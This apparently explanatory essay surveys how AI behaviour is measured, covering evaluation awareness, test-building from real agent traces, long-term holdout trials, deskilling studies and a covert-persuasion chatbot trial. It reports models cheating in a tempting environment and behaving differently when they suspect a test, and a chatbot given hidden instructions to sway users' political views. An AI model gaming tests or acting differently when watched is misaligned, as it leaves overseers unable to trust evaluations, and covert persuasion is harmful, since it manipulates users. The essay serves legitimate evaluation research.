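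A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently, and the 96% would be easier to interpret next to a figure for ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, scheduled tests will overstate how well it behaves with customers. If its suspicions change from one version to the next, its test results can change even when its ordinary behaviour hasn't.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite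 effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose incorrectly.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that found a change in the opposite direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment that tempted models to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The finding may be consistent with the OpenAI result, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

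Anthropic has looked for signs that its models recognise tests, both inside the models and in their text. For Mythos 5.2, its investigators linked test recognition to a specific choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much test recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An operator needs to know both the size and the direction of the change to correct a test score.

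Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR examined part of that report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

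Jurkovic and colleagues thought the result was probably correct but didn't trust the method used to reach it. Their own review was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

### Tests built from real traffic

One response is to build tests from what users have really asked, so that the tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes "deployment simulation" among the company's methods. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that turns recorded agent traces into tests in four steps:

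1. A simple rule searches the traces for a possible problem, such as an agent that ignores an error message.
2. A language model reads a condensed version of the trace and decides whether the problem really occurred.
3. The system cuts the trace at that point and gives the history to the model under test.
4. It scores the model's next action against written criteria.

In one example, an agent tried to install software and got an error message that listed three solutions. It tried something else and got the same error. At that point in the trace, Kimi-K3 chose one of the listed solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the software was already there. The search rule had flagged the trace for the wrong reason, because it failed to match a setting that was written differently, but the language model confirmed the problem on other grounds.

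Replaying recorded conversations through a new model works best for a single step. If the new model acts differently from the old one, the recorded tool results no longer match its actions, and someone has to simulate what would have happened next. The operator also needs the right to reuse customers' conversations and has to keep adding new ones as requests change.

There is some evidence that replaying past conversations can predict a chatbot's live behaviour. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue about universal basic income when the subject fitted the conversation. They replayed participants' earlier conversations under these instructions to estimate how often the chatbot would raise the subject. In the real trial, the third of participants with the highest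 predicted rate had an average of 1.87 such conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third. Replay did not predict the chatbot's effect on opinions, which changed no more in the highest third than in the lowest.

### Effects that appear months later

A trace ends when the task does, but some effects begin afterwards. Code can pass every test and still be so hard to understand that the next change takes twice as long. People may also come to depend on a model and lose the ability to work without it.

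To detect lost skill, researchers have to test people without the model. Bastani and colleagues let some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise maths with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. Monitoring only the practice sessions would have missed this harm. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided it.

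Conventional models may have the same effect. After four Polish clinics introduced an image-recognition system for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop.

A long-term holdout group provides stronger evidence. A company withholds a new feature from a random few per cent of users for months and compares them with everyone else. Online services ran long experiments like this well before generative AI. In 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described how Google measured whether people learn to ignore adverts. Google showed two random groups different adverts, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned. Poor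 adverts made people less likely to click on adverts later, and Google used the findings to halve the number of adverts in its mobile search results.

A company could test for lost skill in the same way, by giving both groups the same task after six months, without the assistant. The test would understate the loss if people in the holdout group used a rival assistant. For example, if using an assistant lowers scores by four points, and half of the holdout group uses a rival with the same effect, the measured difference is only two points.

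If a holdout is impossible, researchers can follow a cohort of people who started using the model at about the same time, and keep contacting them even after they stop using it. This shows how their skills or habits change, but not what would have happened without the model, because people choose whether to use it.

Researchers can shorten the wait for a delayed outcome by using older data to find an early indicator that predicts it. Google, for example, used short-term measures of advert quality to predict whether people would click less in future. This works only if the new product affects the later outcome through the early indicator and the old relationship between them still holds.

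AI-written code could break that relationship. Suppose that in past projects, every hour of repairs in the first month led to five more over the following year. If AI-written code needs ten fewer hours of repairs in its first month, the old data predicts a saving of 50 hours over the following year. But if programmers don't understand the code, later changes could take 80 hours longer than before, so the code would add work instead of saving time.

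### What multi-week trials have found

Only a few randomised trials have followed chatbot users for several weeks. In a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks with different kinds of voice and conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show how people would have fared without one.

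Velez and colleagues had a better comparison for the effect they wanted to measure. They built their own chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

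The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the hidden effect. A short test would therefore have badly overstated the effect of ordinary use, partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered it.

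The trial also shows why a company shouldn't rely on usage data alone for early warning. People in the hidden-persuasion group sent about as many messages as the others, but they were less willing to keep using the service or recommend it to a friend.

Measuring people before the trial probably made the main result much more precise. Its standard error was 0.018, while a simple comparison of groups that size would have given about 0.04. Without the earlier measurements, Velez and colleagues would have needed about five times as many people to get the same precision.

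### When the model changes during a trial

Participants in the eight-week trial used a mix of DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 rather than one fixed model. In a separate experiment with open persuasion, the effects were 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Claude, a difference that could be due to chance. Velez and colleagues also added a daily economics story and suggested topics during the trial, after which the share of the first group that had encountered the subject rose to 60%. Every group got these additions, so the comparison between groups stayed fair. But the result applies to that mix of models and to a service that changed during the trial.

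Replacing the model partway through a trial would make the result even harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant lowers people's scores on a skills test by half a point a week, and after four weeks the provider replaces it with a harmless version. After eight weeks, scores have fallen by two points. A single version that lowered scores by a quarter of a point a week would produce the same result, but it would keep lowering them after the trial. Weekly tests would show that the decline stopped in week four, but it might have stopped then even without the replacement.

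Researchers can separate these explanations if they control the replacement. They could move a random half of users to the new version in week four and leave the rest on the old one until the end. This is practical for an eight-week trial. A five-year study of lost skill would outlast most hosted versions, so it could measure the effect of using a service, but probably not of any one model. A clinic that runs its own image-recognition system could keep the same version throughout.
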